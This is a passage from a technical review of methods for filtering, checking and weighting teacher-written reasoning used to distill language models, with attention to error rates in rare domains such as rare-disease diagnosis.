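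Keeping everything also means training on twice as many records, so the fairer comparison is with the random half. Compared with that half, both correctness checks helped on the code data and hurt on the other two datasets. On the maths benchmarks alone, the student trained on a random half of the maths data scored 64.8 percent, against 62.3 percent with majority voting and 61.4 percent with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts.

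None of these filters used gold answers. GPT-4o-mini is much weaker at maths than DeepSeek-R1 and probably rejected many correct rationales. The experiment is good evidence against these particular filters, but weaker evidence against filtering with gold answers.

An earlier OpenThoughts dataset comes closer to a real answer filter. Its developers checked the maths answers against reference answers and ran the programs against tests, but did not check the science records. Guha and colleagues later trained student models on this dataset and on a version without the checks.

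| Student size | Checked data | Unchecked data |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 41.9% | 45.0% |
| 32 billion parameters | 64.5% | 62.1% |

Both gaps are larger than the error from repeated testing. But that error doesn't cover differences between training runs, so the reversal could be partly chance. If the reversal is real, one explanation is that the small student still had a lot to gain from more reasoning of any quality, while the large one was close enough to its teacher for errors to hold it back. The unchecked version presumably had more records.

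Filtering code with tests written by a language model did not improve the student. Two students were each trained on 16,000 records. The one trained on programs that had passed tests written by GPT-4o-mini scored 36.0 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, while the one trained on a random sample scored 38.5 percent. The student trained on filtered programs also did worse on two other coding benchmarks. Nobody had checked the tests, so a correct program could fail a faulty test.

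In *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, Chan, Pu and colleagues (2024) checked a teacher's answers against gold answers on Spider, a set of questions that a model answers by writing a database query. The models are now old. The teacher, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 77.3 percent, and the student, Llama 2 7B, scored 23.7 percent before training. Filtering brought no significant gain, whether the filtered set was the same size as the unfiltered set or smaller. Drawing more samples helped the student far more. With 1,000 questions, its accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent as the number of unfiltered samples grew from 1,000 to 25,000.

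The newest comparison suggests that wrong-answer rationales are worth keeping when many of their steps are valid. In *Stepwise-Querying*, Yu, Wang and Wang (2026) built rationales by asking the teacher for a short solution and then querying it separately about each step. They report, without figures, that students trained on unfiltered data beat those trained only on correct answers. They also tested four students on GSM8K by adding back two groups of rationales that an answer filter would remove. Adding wrong-answer rationales with many valid steps raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points over correct answers alone, while adding those with few valid steps lowered it for all four students.

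The DC-CoT benchmark, introduced in *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning*, did find a gain from filtering. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student on rationales from Gemini 1.5 Pro and tested it on seven text tasks, mostly everyday knowledge, logic and maths. The student averaged 41.81 percent after training on all the rationales and 44.73 percent after training on only those with correct answers, a gain of 2.92 points. The paper reports a gain of 1.93 points because its table gives the "No Selection" score as 42.80, which repeats the row for a student trained on answers without rationales. The reported gain therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

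The filter raised the score on all seven text tasks. The largest gain was on ARC, a set of school science questions, where accuracy rose from 55.6 to 62.9 percent. Outside text, accuracy rose from 54.0 to 67.6 percent on questions about images of simple shapes but fell from 22.8 to 14.7 percent on tasks that involve using websites.

Even with this gain, the student scored slightly lower than it had before any training, when it averaged 45.90 percent with a prompt to reason step by step. Filtering reduced the harm from this data but didn't make distillation worthwhile.

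### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the training set. A filter changes both the quality and the amount of data, and the amount can matter more. In OpenThoughts and in the Spider experiment, more records generally meant higher scores, so a filter helped only if the gain in quality outweighed the loss of records. In DC-CoT, fewer records were better. When Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of data on four of the seven tasks, the student averaged 64.5 percent after training on a quarter of it and 49.3 percent after training on all of it. A filter could have raised the score there just by making the training set smaller, and DC-CoT has no random subset of the same size as the filtered set to rule this out.

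Filters also remove a larger share of hard questions than easy ones, because the teacher gets more of the hard ones wrong. In one test, GPT-4o-mini graded maths problems from 1 to 10 for difficulty, and DeepSeek-R1 solved over 75 percent at the easiest level but under 57 percent at the hardest. Hard questions are often the most useful. Guha and colleagues raised a student's average score from 39.7 to 43.0 percent by selecting the hardest coding questions instead of random ones. In the Spider experiment, the teacher failed on about 10 percent of the questions, and Chan and colleagues suggest that losing these may have cancelled the benefit of cleaner answers.

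Some of the maths questions in the earlier OpenThoughts dataset asked for proofs, which have no final answer for a script to check. Removing these questions also lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average from 41.9 to 39.4 percent.

An answer filter also deletes useful partial reasoning, because a maths rationale with a wrong answer may contain only one local mistake. This would explain why, in *Stepwise-Querying*, the useful wrong answers were the ones with many valid steps.

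Finally, most of these experiments used teachers that were good at the subject, so filtering had few rationales to remove. If a teacher knows the answers to 90 percent of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random, only 7.5 percent of its rationales end in a wrong answer, and removing so few can hardly change the student much. If it knows only 30 percent, more than half end in a wrong answer.

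### What carries over to rare domains

These results don't justify skipping the filter in a rare domain. Without it, over three quarters of the rationales from the best language model in Reese and colleagues' rare-disease test would end in a wrong diagnosis. That is far above any error rate in OpenThoughts or the Spider experiment.

The argument that students can learn from partly correct reasoning is also weaker in rare domains. A student can still learn a method that works on other problems from a maths rationale with a slip in its last line, but a medical rationale that ends with the wrong disease often contains false facts that the student can't correct. Filtering on gold answers will therefore probably help more in rare domains than it did in these experiments, although none of them measured this.

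The filter tilts the data towards common diseases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 four-option questions concern common diseases and 100 concern rare ones. The teacher guesses at random on 10 percent of the common-disease questions and 70 percent of the rare-disease ones, and answers the rest correctly. After one attempt at each question, the filter keeps about 833 rationales on common diseases and 48 on rare ones, so the rare share of the data drops from 10 to 5.4 percent. Lucky guesses make up 4.5 percent of all the kept rationales, but 36.8 percent of those on rare diseases.

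Developers should keep separate counts of the rationales that pass the filter for common and rare subjects, and record how many attempts each one took. A correct answer that the teacher first reached on its eighth attempt is much more likely to be a guess than an answer it got right every time. Questions on rare subjects that the teacher never answered correctly are the best candidates for rationales generated from documents.

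To check whether the filter helps in a particular domain, a developer can train one student on filtered rationales and another on a random unfiltered sample of the same size and subject mix, then test both on held-out gold questions. Without the matched mix, the filtered set would contain fewer rare questions, and the developer could not separate the effect of that loss from the effect of wrong answers.

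### When there are no gold answers

An answer filter needs gold answers to match against, so developers without them use substitutes such as majority voting. The most encouraging result for voting comes from a legal experiment in OpenThoughts. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 2,000 US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or unspecifiable, five times each. Guha and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter student on the 8,300 rationales that agreed with the majority label and another on the 7,360 that matched expert labels.

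| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 73.9% |
| Student trained on majority-checked rationales | 81.9% |
| Student trained on expert-checked rationales | 82.8% |

Both students beat their teacher, and with about 1,520 test opinions, the 0.9-point gap between the students could easily be chance. If both filters started from the same 10,000 rationales, at least 940 of those that passed the majority vote, or 11 percent, contradicted the experts. The student trained on them evidently performed well despite that many wrong labels. But the experiment had no student trained on unfiltered rationales, so it doesn't show that either filter helped.

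It also provides little evidence about a subject like Vanuatu's land law. Supreme Court opinions are among the most discussed legal texts in the world, and the teacher already got most of the labels right. Voting depends on the teacher usually being right. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the developer draws five samples and keeps those that give the majority answer. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, voting cuts the share of wrong answers from 40 to 30 percent, averaged over many such questions. If the teacher is right only 40 percent of the time, voting raises the share from 60 to 70 percent.

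Developers can also use a second model as a checker, but a weak one added little in the GPT-4o-mini results. Scripts can sometimes do partial checks, such as rejecting a gene name that is missing from a curated database or a section number that doesn't exist in the cited act. These checks remove some invented details but don't establish that the answer is right.

The developer can test any of these substitutes by applying it to the teacher's answers on the gold set from the teacher test, then comparing the accuracy of the kept and discarded answers separately for common and rare items. If the kept answers on rare items are no more accurate than the discarded ones, the substitute only reduces the number of rare items in the dataset.

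## Checking individual steps and estimating the error rate

An answer filter keeps rationales that reach the right answer through faulty steps, and it can't run where nobody has written gold answers. In both cases the developer has to check the steps. The developer can then remove bad rationales and estimate the dataset's step-error rate, the share of steps that contain a factual or logical error. In a rare domain the estimate may be more useful than the removal, because it shows whether the data are worth training on.

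### Judges that rate single steps

A judge is a language model that rates another model's text. The developer splits each rationale into steps, gives the judge the question and the steps so far, and asks whether the latest step is correct. In the earlier question about organ damage, a good judge would flag the step that places ribose-5-phosphate isomerase in glycolysis, even though the final answer, the brain, is correct.

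In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four inexpensive models as step judges on PRMBench, a set of maths solutions with labelled errors. The judges labelled 70 to 82 percent of steps correctly. They located the first error in 71 to 77 percent of solutions where a step was logically invalid, but in only 48 to 59 percent where the flaw was subtler, such as a missing condition.

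Showing the judges the correct final answer made almost no difference. The change was not statistically significant in 11 of 12 comparisons, so a developer can't fix a weak judge by giving it the answer. Stronger models would probably do better on these problems. But a maths solution contains most of what a judge needs to check it, whereas a step about a rare enzyme may require a fact the judge never learned.

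Some pipelines run a judge after an answer filter. In *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (Lei, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the answer filter kept rationales that reached the gold answer, and a separate model then removed those with invented or spurious steps. Without the two filters, the average over three benchmarks fell from 69.8 to 65.7 percent for one 7-billion-parameter student and from 69.6 to 56.1 percent for another. Lei and colleagues removed both filters together, so the judge's share of the gain is unknown.

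### Models that check their own work

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had Qwen3 models write and check their own training data without a second model, starting from questions without answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and checked each one in three ways. First it reconstructed the question from the solution alone and compared the result with the real question, to catch solutions to a different problem. Then it looked for factual and logical errors, and finally it judged whether the answer was correct. It repeated each check five times, and a solution entered the training set only if all fifteen verdicts were favourable.

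The 4-billion-parameter model gained an average of 8.4 points on two maths benchmarks, 5.6 on two science benchmarks and 4.2 on two coding benchmarks. The abstract gives figures about twice as large because it adds the two gains in each field. A simpler check, which consisted only of asking five times whether the solution was correct, produced a gain of 4.9 points in maths. Training on the unfiltered solutions made the model worse at coding.

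This benefit is much clearer than in most of the answer-filter experiments. One likely reason is that the model was its own teacher. Its unfiltered solutions contain only what it already does, so anything new has to come from the selection. In ordinary distillation, even unfiltered rationales come from a stronger model.

Repeated checks catch random lapses well. If a model misses an error in half of its checks, independently each time, the error survives all fifteen about once in 33,000 cases. But a model that has wrongly learned that the enzyme belongs to glycolysis will approve that statement all fifteen times. Requiring unanimity also removes correct solutions. A correct solution survives only 46 percent of the time if the model wrongly rejects it in 5 percent of checks, and 3.5 percent of the time if the model rejects it in 20 percent, as it might with an unfamiliar but true claim. The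 strict version of the filter could therefore remove most of the correct material on rare subjects while keeping the model's confident mistakes.

Lee and Liang found that with few solutions per question, stricter checking left too little training data. They also warn that the method can reinforce systematic mistakes. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got slightly worse on one of the two science benchmarks.

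### Agreement across several rationales

Agreement between final answers is weak evidence, as the section on testing the teacher explained. Ling and colleagues' method, CRAFT, looks for agreement between steps. It samples five rationales for a question and finds the terms that recur across them. It deletes steps that share unusually few of these terms, then has a model turn each rationale into a graph, with steps as points and logical dependencies as links. CRAFT merges the five graphs, removes weak links and has the model write a new rationale that follows the merged graph.

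Each link $e$ gets the weight

$$W(e)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{S\,\ni\, e}\big(0.7\,c_S(e)+0.3\,J(e)\big)$$

where the sum covers the rationales $S$ that contain the link, $c_S(e)$ is the model's stated confidence in it, and $J(e)$ is the word overlap between the two steps it connects. Both lie between 0 and 1, and CRAFT removes links that weigh less than 0.3. A link found in only one rationale can weigh at most 0.2, so it always goes. If one rationale in five names the pentose phosphate pathway and the other four name glycolysis, the correct reasoning disappears and the new rationale repeats the error.

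CRAFT had the highest accuracy in seven of eight comparisons with other prompting methods on logic and maths problems. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, GPT-5.4-nano solved 63.2 percent with CRAFT, 57.6 percent with majority voting and 44.1 percent with a single ordinary rationale.

Agreement between rationales seems to contribute less to that improvement than having the model rewrite its reasoning step by step. In a separate test of CRAFT's components, the same model scored 60.6 percent on OlympiadBench with five rationales and 58.1 percent with a single rationale, which has no others to agree with. Across all eight comparisons, using one rationale lowered the score by an average of 2.4 points.

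Ling and colleagues acknowledge that consensus can amplify errors when many rationales share the same wrong pattern. They did not train a student on the rewritten rationales. These rationales scored higher on automatic measures of fluency and consistency with the problem, but a rationale can have both qualities and still contain a false fact.

### Rules from a knowledge base

A checker can catch an error that the teacher always makes if the checker gets its facts from a source other than the teacher. In *CausalOPD*, Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026) tried this in three fields: faults in buildings' air-handling units, diagnosis of 18 respiratory conditions, and court judgments on insider trading. For each field, they built a knowledge base of causal rules, relations between entities and other constraints.

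The student has to write its reasoning in a fixed form. Each step states the evidence it uses, the rule it applies and the conclusion it draws, and the steps proceed from evidence to mechanism to final conclusion. A model then compares each step with the relevant rules and gives one of three verdicts:

- **Verified** means that the rules cover the step and support it.
- **Violated** means that the step contradicts a rule.
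- **Unresolved** means that the rules or the evidence are insufficient, or that the rules conflict.

Correction begins at the first violated step. Later steps may follow logically from the false one, so correcting each of them separately would miss the cause. If any earlier step is unresolved, the main procedure doesn't use that rationale, since the real error might lie there.

A rule-based check of the enzyme example would need a knowledge-base entry that assigns ribose-5-phosphate isomerase to the pentose phosphate pathway. The check would then mark the glycolysis step as a violation, no matter how many of the teacher's rationales repeat it. For Vanuatu's customary land law, which has few written rules, it would leave most steps unresolved. That is less useful, but the developer can see the gap, whereas an uninformed judge might approve the same steps.

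Zhang and colleagues compared the checker's verdicts with reference chains of reasoning they had built separately. The checker caught 95.9 to 97.8 percent of the wrong steps and correctly identified the first error in 96.9 to 98.5 percent of the rationales that contained one. These figures are favourable because the checker was also given the correct final conclusion. On the hardest cases, where the student's conclusion was wrong, agreement with the reference chains fell to between 85.8 and 91.0 percent. The rules also covered nearly every step, which a developer can't expect in a field with little documentation.

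The same reference chains show how much an answer filter would have missed. The teacher, Qwen3.7-max, answered the test cases without the knowledge base. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Field | Correct conclusion | Every step verified | Correct conclusions without fully verified reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-handling faults | 79.3% | 73.0% | at least 8% |
| Respiratory diagnosis | 80.4% | 56.9% | at least 29% |
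| Insider-trading judgments | 79.5% | 73.4% | at least 8% |

Some of these rationales may have failed because a step was missing or unresolved rather than false. Still, accuracy is almost the same across the three fields while the quality of the reasoning differs greatly, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem with the medical data.

In the first of three training phases, an 8-billion-parameter student learned from teacher rationales that had been repeatedly checked and revised. In the second, it wrote its own rationales and was fine-tuned on repaired versions, which taught it to resume from the last verified step before an error. In the third, reinforcement learning rewarded it for finding its own repairs from that step. The table gives averages over the three fields for the full method and for versions that each lack one part.

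| Version | Every step verified | Correct conclusions with a confirmed wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction of the whole response, not from the first wrong step | 64.4% | 9.2% |
| Teacher's own judgment in place of the rules | 60.7% | 15.8% |
| First phase on unrevised teacher rationales | 54.2% | 18.4% |

The two bottom rows matter most for distillation. When the checker relied on what the teacher already knew, the share of fully verified rationales fell by 22.5 points. Without revision of the teacher's rationales, it fell by 28.9 points, even though Zhang and colleagues kept the amount of training data the same. In OpenThoughts, by contrast, filtering rarely helped. The results differ partly because revision repairs rationales instead of discarding them, and partly because OpenThoughts measured only final answers. But final-answer accuracy also fell here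 without revision, from 88.6 to 69.3 percent.

A weaker teacher in the same pipeline produced nearly the same result, 82.5 percent, which suggests that the rules contributed more than the teacher's own knowledge. None of the three fields is rare in the sense used here. The method can also certify only what is in its knowledge base.

### Estimating the error rate from a sample

A developer doesn't have to check every step to learn roughly how many are wrong. A specialist with access to reliable sources can check a random sample. If a share $p$ of $n$ sampled steps is wrong, the 95 percent margin of error is about

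$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 60 of 200 steps are wrong, the estimate is 30 percent, plus or minus about 6 points. Halving the margin requires checking four times as many steps. At three minutes per step, 200 steps would take the specialist ten hours. The formula is unreliable when errors are very rare. If the specialist finds none in 200 steps, the true rate may still be above zero, but the developer can be 95 percent confident that it is below about 1.5 percent.

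The formula also assumes that the sampled steps are independent. Steps from the same rationale usually aren't, because a false premise in one step invalidates the steps that depend on it. If the specialist reads $m$ steps from each rationale and errors within a rationale have a correlation of $\rho$, the margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. With 20 complete rationales of ten steps each and a correlation of 0.3, the margin almost doubles, from 6 to 12 points. The developer should therefore draw single steps from the whole dataset and show the specialist the preceding text for context.

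Rare subjects need their own sample. If they account for 5 percent of the steps, a general sample of 200 contains about ten of them. An error rate of 30 percent among those ten would have a margin of error of 28 percentage points, so the sample would provide almost no information about the part of the data most likely to be wrong.

Even a low step-error rate can mean many flawed rationales. If 5 percent of steps are wrong and errors fall independently, about 40 percent of ten-step rationales contain at least one wrong step. If the errors cluster in a few rationales, the share is smaller, and removing whole rationales discards less of the data.

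### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A judge can label a whole dataset for much less than a specialist would charge, but the share of steps it flags isn't the error rate. The difference depends on two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of wrong steps that it flags, and specificity is the share of correct steps that it leaves alone. If the true error rate is $\pi$, the flagged rate $f$ consists of the errors it catches and its false alarms:

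$$f=\mathrm{Se}\cdot\pi+(1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\pi=\frac{f+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect screening tests. Suppose a judge with a specificity of 0.9 flags 30 percent of steps. The true error rate is 29 percent if the judge's sensitivity is 0.8, but 50 percent if it is 0.5. In the second case, 500 of every 1,000 steps are wrong, and the judge flags 250 of them along with 50 correct steps, for a total of 300. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge flags wrong and correct steps at the same rate, so the error rate can't be calculated from the share of steps flagged.

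Sensitivity is likely to be low in a rare domain, because a judge that lacks information about the correct pathway has no basis for flagging a wrong one. The invented figures below illustrate this effect.

| | Common diseases | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that are wrong | 15% | 50% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Steps flagged | 20.5% | 20% |
| Wrong steps among those not flagged | 3.8% | 43.8% |

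The judge flags about a fifth of the steps in both groups, so their error rates look the same. A developer who measured sensitivity on common diseases and applied it to rare ones would estimate the rare-disease error rate at 14 percent instead of 50. Filtering out flagged steps would greatly reduce the error rate in the common-disease data but hardly change it in the rare-disease data. An uninformed judge can also have low specificity if it flags true statements because they are unfamiliar. The data then appear to contain more errors than they do, and filtering removes the facts the student most needs.

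The worst case is a judge that has learned the same false fact as the teacher. Its sensitivity to that error is zero, and it may flag a correct step as a mistake. Using a judge from another model family reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models from different families share some errors.

Model judges may also share a bias towards the way models write. In *CHIMERA*, Zhu and colleagues had two models rank maths and physics problems with the sources hidden, giving 3 points to the best of three and 1 to the worst. Problems by GPT-5 averaged 2.67 and 2.53 points, while those from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions by human experts, averaged 1.14 and 1.30. The GPT-5 problems may really have been clearer, but one of the judges, o4-mini, had already approved them when it filtered the dataset. Neither ranking measured whether the answers were correct.

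The correction requires the judge's sensitivity on the rare domain itself. A developer can measure this with little effort by planting errors in correct rationales, but planted errors are often easier to spot than the teacher's own. Running the judge on steps that a specialist has already labelled gives a better estimate.

Those labels may make the judge unnecessary for a single dataset. Suppose the specialist finds 100 wrong steps in 200, and the judge flagged 50 of them. The labels alone give an error rate between 43 and 57 percent. If the judge then flags 30 percent of the full dataset, the uncertainty in its sensitivity gives a corrected rate between 40 and 66 percent, even if its specificity is known to be exactly 0.9. The judge becomes worthwhile when the same teacher produces many more batches on the same subjects. A new teacher may make different errors, so the developer would have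 to measure the judge's sensitivity again.

### Selecting rationales that suit the student

Several methods rank or weight rationales instead of verifying them. Most use the teacher's or the student's probabilities, so a false step can score well.

*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addressed rationales that don't support their answers. In a sample of 100 written by GPT-3, 37 percent failed to justify the answer. One question asks whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, and an ordinary rationale explained that the back is a part of the body and not a fruit. SCOTT shows the teacher the gold answer $a^*$ and favours tokens that become more probable with that answer than with a wrong one, $a'$:

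$$\log P(t\mid q,a^*)+\log\frac{P(t\mid q,a^*)}{P(t\mid q,a')}$$

Here $t$ is a candidate token and $q$ is the question, and both probabilities also depend on the worked examples and the text so far. Human readers judged that 63 percent of the resulting rationales supported the answer, compared with 48 percent of ordinary ones. The readers agreed with each other only moderately.

SCOTT also trains the student to follow its rationale. The teacher writes a justification of a wrong answer, and the student learns to give that answer when it sees the justification. The loss covers only the answer, so the student doesn't learn to write the false reasoning. Its answers then depend more on its rationales, which makes errors easier to trace, but the procedure doesn't test whether a rationale is true. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, SCOTT was about as accurate as standard distillation. In a later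 comparison by Xie and colleagues, it averaged 31.6 percent, against 44.3 percent for standard distillation.

The weighted loss of Xie and colleagues, described earlier, reduces the influence of records that the student finds improbable. Their full method, CoPeD, adds a second task in which the student sees a rationale marked as wrong and learns to rewrite it. Adding this task raised the 7-billion-parameter student's average from 49.4 percent with the weighting alone to 52.9 percent. CoPeD initially treats a rationale as correct if its answer is correct, so, like an answer filter, it starts with some rationales that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The weights then measure how well each record fits the student.

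Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, score a rationale by how much it helps the student predict the gold answer. Their measure, rationale difficulty, is

$$\mathrm{RD}(r,q)=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_S(a\mid r,q)}{\mathrm{PPL}_S(a\mid q)}$$

where $\mathrm{PPL}_S$ is the student's perplexity on the gold answer $a$, with and without the rationale $r$. Lower is better. Their method, MoRSD, first raises the share of rationales with correct answers to a chosen level, then removes near-duplicates and keeps the three rationales per question with the lowest scores. It deliberately retains some that ended in a wrong answer, if they still make the gold answer easier to predict. On four benchmarks, a 250-million-parameter student averaged 66.4 percent with this selection and 65.4 percent with correct rationales only. Replacing the gold answers with the teacher's own answers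 lowered accuracy on all four, so the method doesn't remove the need for an answer key.

A false but persuasive rationale can have a very low score. For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the answer's probability. Suppose the student gives "brain" a probability of 0.1 without a rationale. A false rationale, that the enzyme belongs to glycolysis and the brain runs on glucose, raises this to 0.8 because the student has learned that the brain needs glucose. A correct rationale based on the pentose phosphate pathway, which the student has barely learned, raises it only to 0.4. The scores are 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so MoRSD ranks the false rationale higher. A rationale that states the answer early would presumably score well too, although Lee and colleagues found such rationales harmful. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their score may not reflect logical soundness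 and may be less reliable across domains and languages.

*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and Shen, 2026) selects corrections that the student could plausibly have written. The student attempts each maths problem five times. If most attempts fail and at least 80 percent of the wrong answers match, the method classes the error as stubborn and prompts the teacher to address that misconception. If the wrong answers vary, it prompts the teacher for a complete solution framework. The teacher writes five corrections. A script discards those with a wrong final answer, and from the rest the method keeps the one whose first eight sentences after the student's error are most probable under the student model.

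Zhu and colleagues included a control that many selection studies lack, a random choice among the same candidates with correct answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student averaged 79.0 percent with their selection and 76.6 percent with the random choice, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student averaged 80.0 and 79.0 percent. Choosing rationales that fit the student therefore helps somewhat beyond filtering for correct answers in maths, where the student already has most of the facts. The method checks only the final answer and drops any problem that the teacher never answers correctly.

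In a rare domain, these scores, like the weighted loss, penalise true facts that are new to the student. A developer can still use them, but only to choose among rationales whose facts a specialist or a knowledge base has already confirmed. A developer who applies them before that check could discard the correct version and leave the specialist only familiar-sounding errors to review.

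## Deciding how much synthetic data to add in a rare domain

After estimating how often the teacher is wrong, a developer still has to decide how many rationales to train on. More data can make up for random errors, but many of the teacher's errors in a rare domain are systematic, and extra rationales with those errors can make the student worse on the subjects the developer most wants it to learn.

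### What a noisy example is worth

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies how a learner can cope with incorrect training labels. Each example has one of two labels, such as "this gene causes the disease" or "it doesn't", and each label is flipped at random with probability $e$. The learner picks the candidate rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

A rule with a true error rate of $r$ disagrees with a label in two situations. Either the label is correct and the rule is wrong, or the label is flipped and the rule is right. The total disagreement rate is

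$$(1-e)\,r+e\,(1-r)=e+(1-2e)\,r$$

If 30 percent of labels are flipped, a perfect rule disagrees with 30 percent of them, and a rule that is wrong in 10 percent of cases disagrees with 34 percent. The better rule still comes out ahead, but its lead has shrunk from 10 points to 4. Chance variation in a sample falls with the square root of the sample size, so to detect a lead that is $(1-2e)$ times as large, the learner needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many examples. Turned around, $n$ noisy examples are worth roughly

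$$n_{\text{clean}}\approx n\,(1-2e)^2$$

| Share of labels flipped | Clean examples that 10,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8,100 |
| 15% | 4,900 |
| 30% | 1,600 |
| 45% | 100 |

The full bound, as Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, restates it, is

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2e)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples that guarantees a true error below $\varepsilon$, $|H|$ is the number of candidate rules, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of failure. With a million rules, a target error of 10 percent and a 5 percent risk, the bound is about 3,500 examples when almost no labels are flipped and 21,900 when 30 percent are. These bounds cover the worst case, so a real learner may need far fewer examples.

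Random label flips can do little harm. Gekhman and colleagues flipped a random portion of the labels in a set of 100,000 machine-written summaries, enough to lower label accuracy to that of an older dataset. The score of an 11-billion-parameter student fell only from 86.4 to 85.5, and that of a much smaller student fell from 81.9 to 79.1.

Noisy data can still do harm if a developer mixes it with clean data and weights every example equally. If a developer with 500 clean examples adds 10,000 with 45 percent of their labels flipped, the mixture has an error rate of 42.9 percent. By the formula, its 10,500 examples are worth only 214 clean ones. The mixture is worth more than the original 500 only if the developer adds over 40,000 noisy examples. With 30 percent of labels flipped, adding 10,000 examples raises the value from 500 clean examples to about 1,930.

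### Why more rationales don't remove systematic errors

The formula depends on the correct label being in the majority for every kind of question. It depends less on the errors being random. Diochnos shows that a learner needs no more examples when an adversary chooses which labels to flip than when labels are flipped at random, provided that every label has the same probability, below one half, of being open to tampering. The guarantee no longer holds when errors can concentrate on a few questions.

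A proof by Kearns and Li, which Diochnos reproduces, shows that a small overall error rate can make a rare domain impossible to learn. Suppose 95 percent of cases concern common diseases and 5 percent a rare one, and an adversary puts all the errors into the rare cases. Out of 10,000 examples, 9,048 are about common diseases and correct, 476 are about the rare disease and correct, and 476 are about the rare disease and wrong. The overall error rate is 4.8 percent, but no learner can tell from these examples which of the two labels is right for the rare disease, and a million more in the same proportions wouldn't help. If the same errors were spread at random over all the examples, they would reduce the data's value by 18 percent.

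A systematic error such as the glycolysis one produces this pattern without an adversary, and it makes the wrong answer far more common than the right one. Adding more of the same data therefore can't bring the student's error rate below the floor this error sets.

Where no gold answers correct the teacher, a developer can estimate whether synthetic data will help by comparing the teacher's and student's accuracy on a gold set before generating any training data. With enough rationales, a student that copies faithfully ends up about as accurate as its teacher on each group of questions. Suppose the student starts at 40 percent on common diseases and 12 percent on rare ones, while the teacher scores 80 and 8 percent. Adding data should help with the common diseases and hurt with the rare ones. In practice, the student won't copy perfectly, and the two models may have learned different facts,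 so the comparison suggests whether accuracy will rise or fall but doesn't predict by how much.

Systematic errors are also harder to notice during training. Under random noise, even the best rule disagrees with the labels at a rate of $e$, which Angluin and Laird used to estimate $e$ from the data alone. But a student can fit systematic errors perfectly, so a low training loss doesn't mean that the rationales are accurate.

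Finally, a rationale contains many statements instead of one label, and those statements have different error rates. A set of 10,000 rationales may be as useful as thousands of clean examples for teaching the form of a diagnosis but useless for teaching a particular enzyme's pathway.

### A rare-disease experiment

*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) reports the most detailed test in a rare domain. The test used ZebraMap, a collection of patient descriptions from published case reports. The training set had 18,388 cases of 1,090 diseases, and the test set had eight cases for each of 250 diseases. Each test disease had between 1 and 226 training cases, with a median of 17.

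For each training case, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher received the patient description and the correct diagnosis, with instructions not to use the diagnosis explicitly until the end of its reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student then learned to write the rationale and the diagnosis from the description alone. Because the teacher had the correct diagnosis, wrong final answers should have been rare in the training data, and the remaining problems were in the reasoning.

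One of these problems was that phrases referring to the ground truth were left in the rationales. In a case of nemaline myopathy, a muscle disease, the teacher discussed an 18-year-old's weak face and legs and slightly raised level of a blood enzyme, then wrote "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". The researchers trained one student on the raw rationales and another on rationales from which a script had deleted such phrases. In the myopathy example, the script deleted only one sentence.

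| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training, answering without reasoning | 6.9% | 5.4–8.3% |
| Teacher, without the diagnosis | 15.5% | 13.3–17.9% |
| Student trained on raw rationales | 17.2% | 14.7–19.8% |
| Student trained on filtered rationales | 19.6% | 17.0–22.3% |

The last three intervals overlap, but all the models answered the same cases, so a paired comparison is more informative. The filtered student beat the teacher by 4.0 points (interval 1.9 to 6.1) and beat the raw student by 2.4 points (interval 0.6 to 4.3). The raw student's 1.6-point lead over the teacher could be due to chance.

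The raw student wrote a "ground truth is X" phrase in 33.9 percent of test cases, although it had not been given a diagnosis, and it named the wrong disease in 89.1 percent of those. In training, the phrase had always introduced a diagnosis given to the teacher, but in the test the student had to guess. It then repeated about three quarters of the wrong guesses as its final diagnosis, in some 450 of the 2,000 test cases. The script detects only one family of phrases, so the share of cases with leaked wording may be higher. In their maths experiments, Lee and colleagues found a similar habit of stating the answer too early.

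| What the raw student wrote | Cases | Teacher | Raw student | Filtered student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such phrase | 1,322 | 17.9% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| The phrase with the correct disease | 74 | 29.7% | 77.0% | 50.0% |
| The phrase with a wrong disease | 604 | 9.6% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

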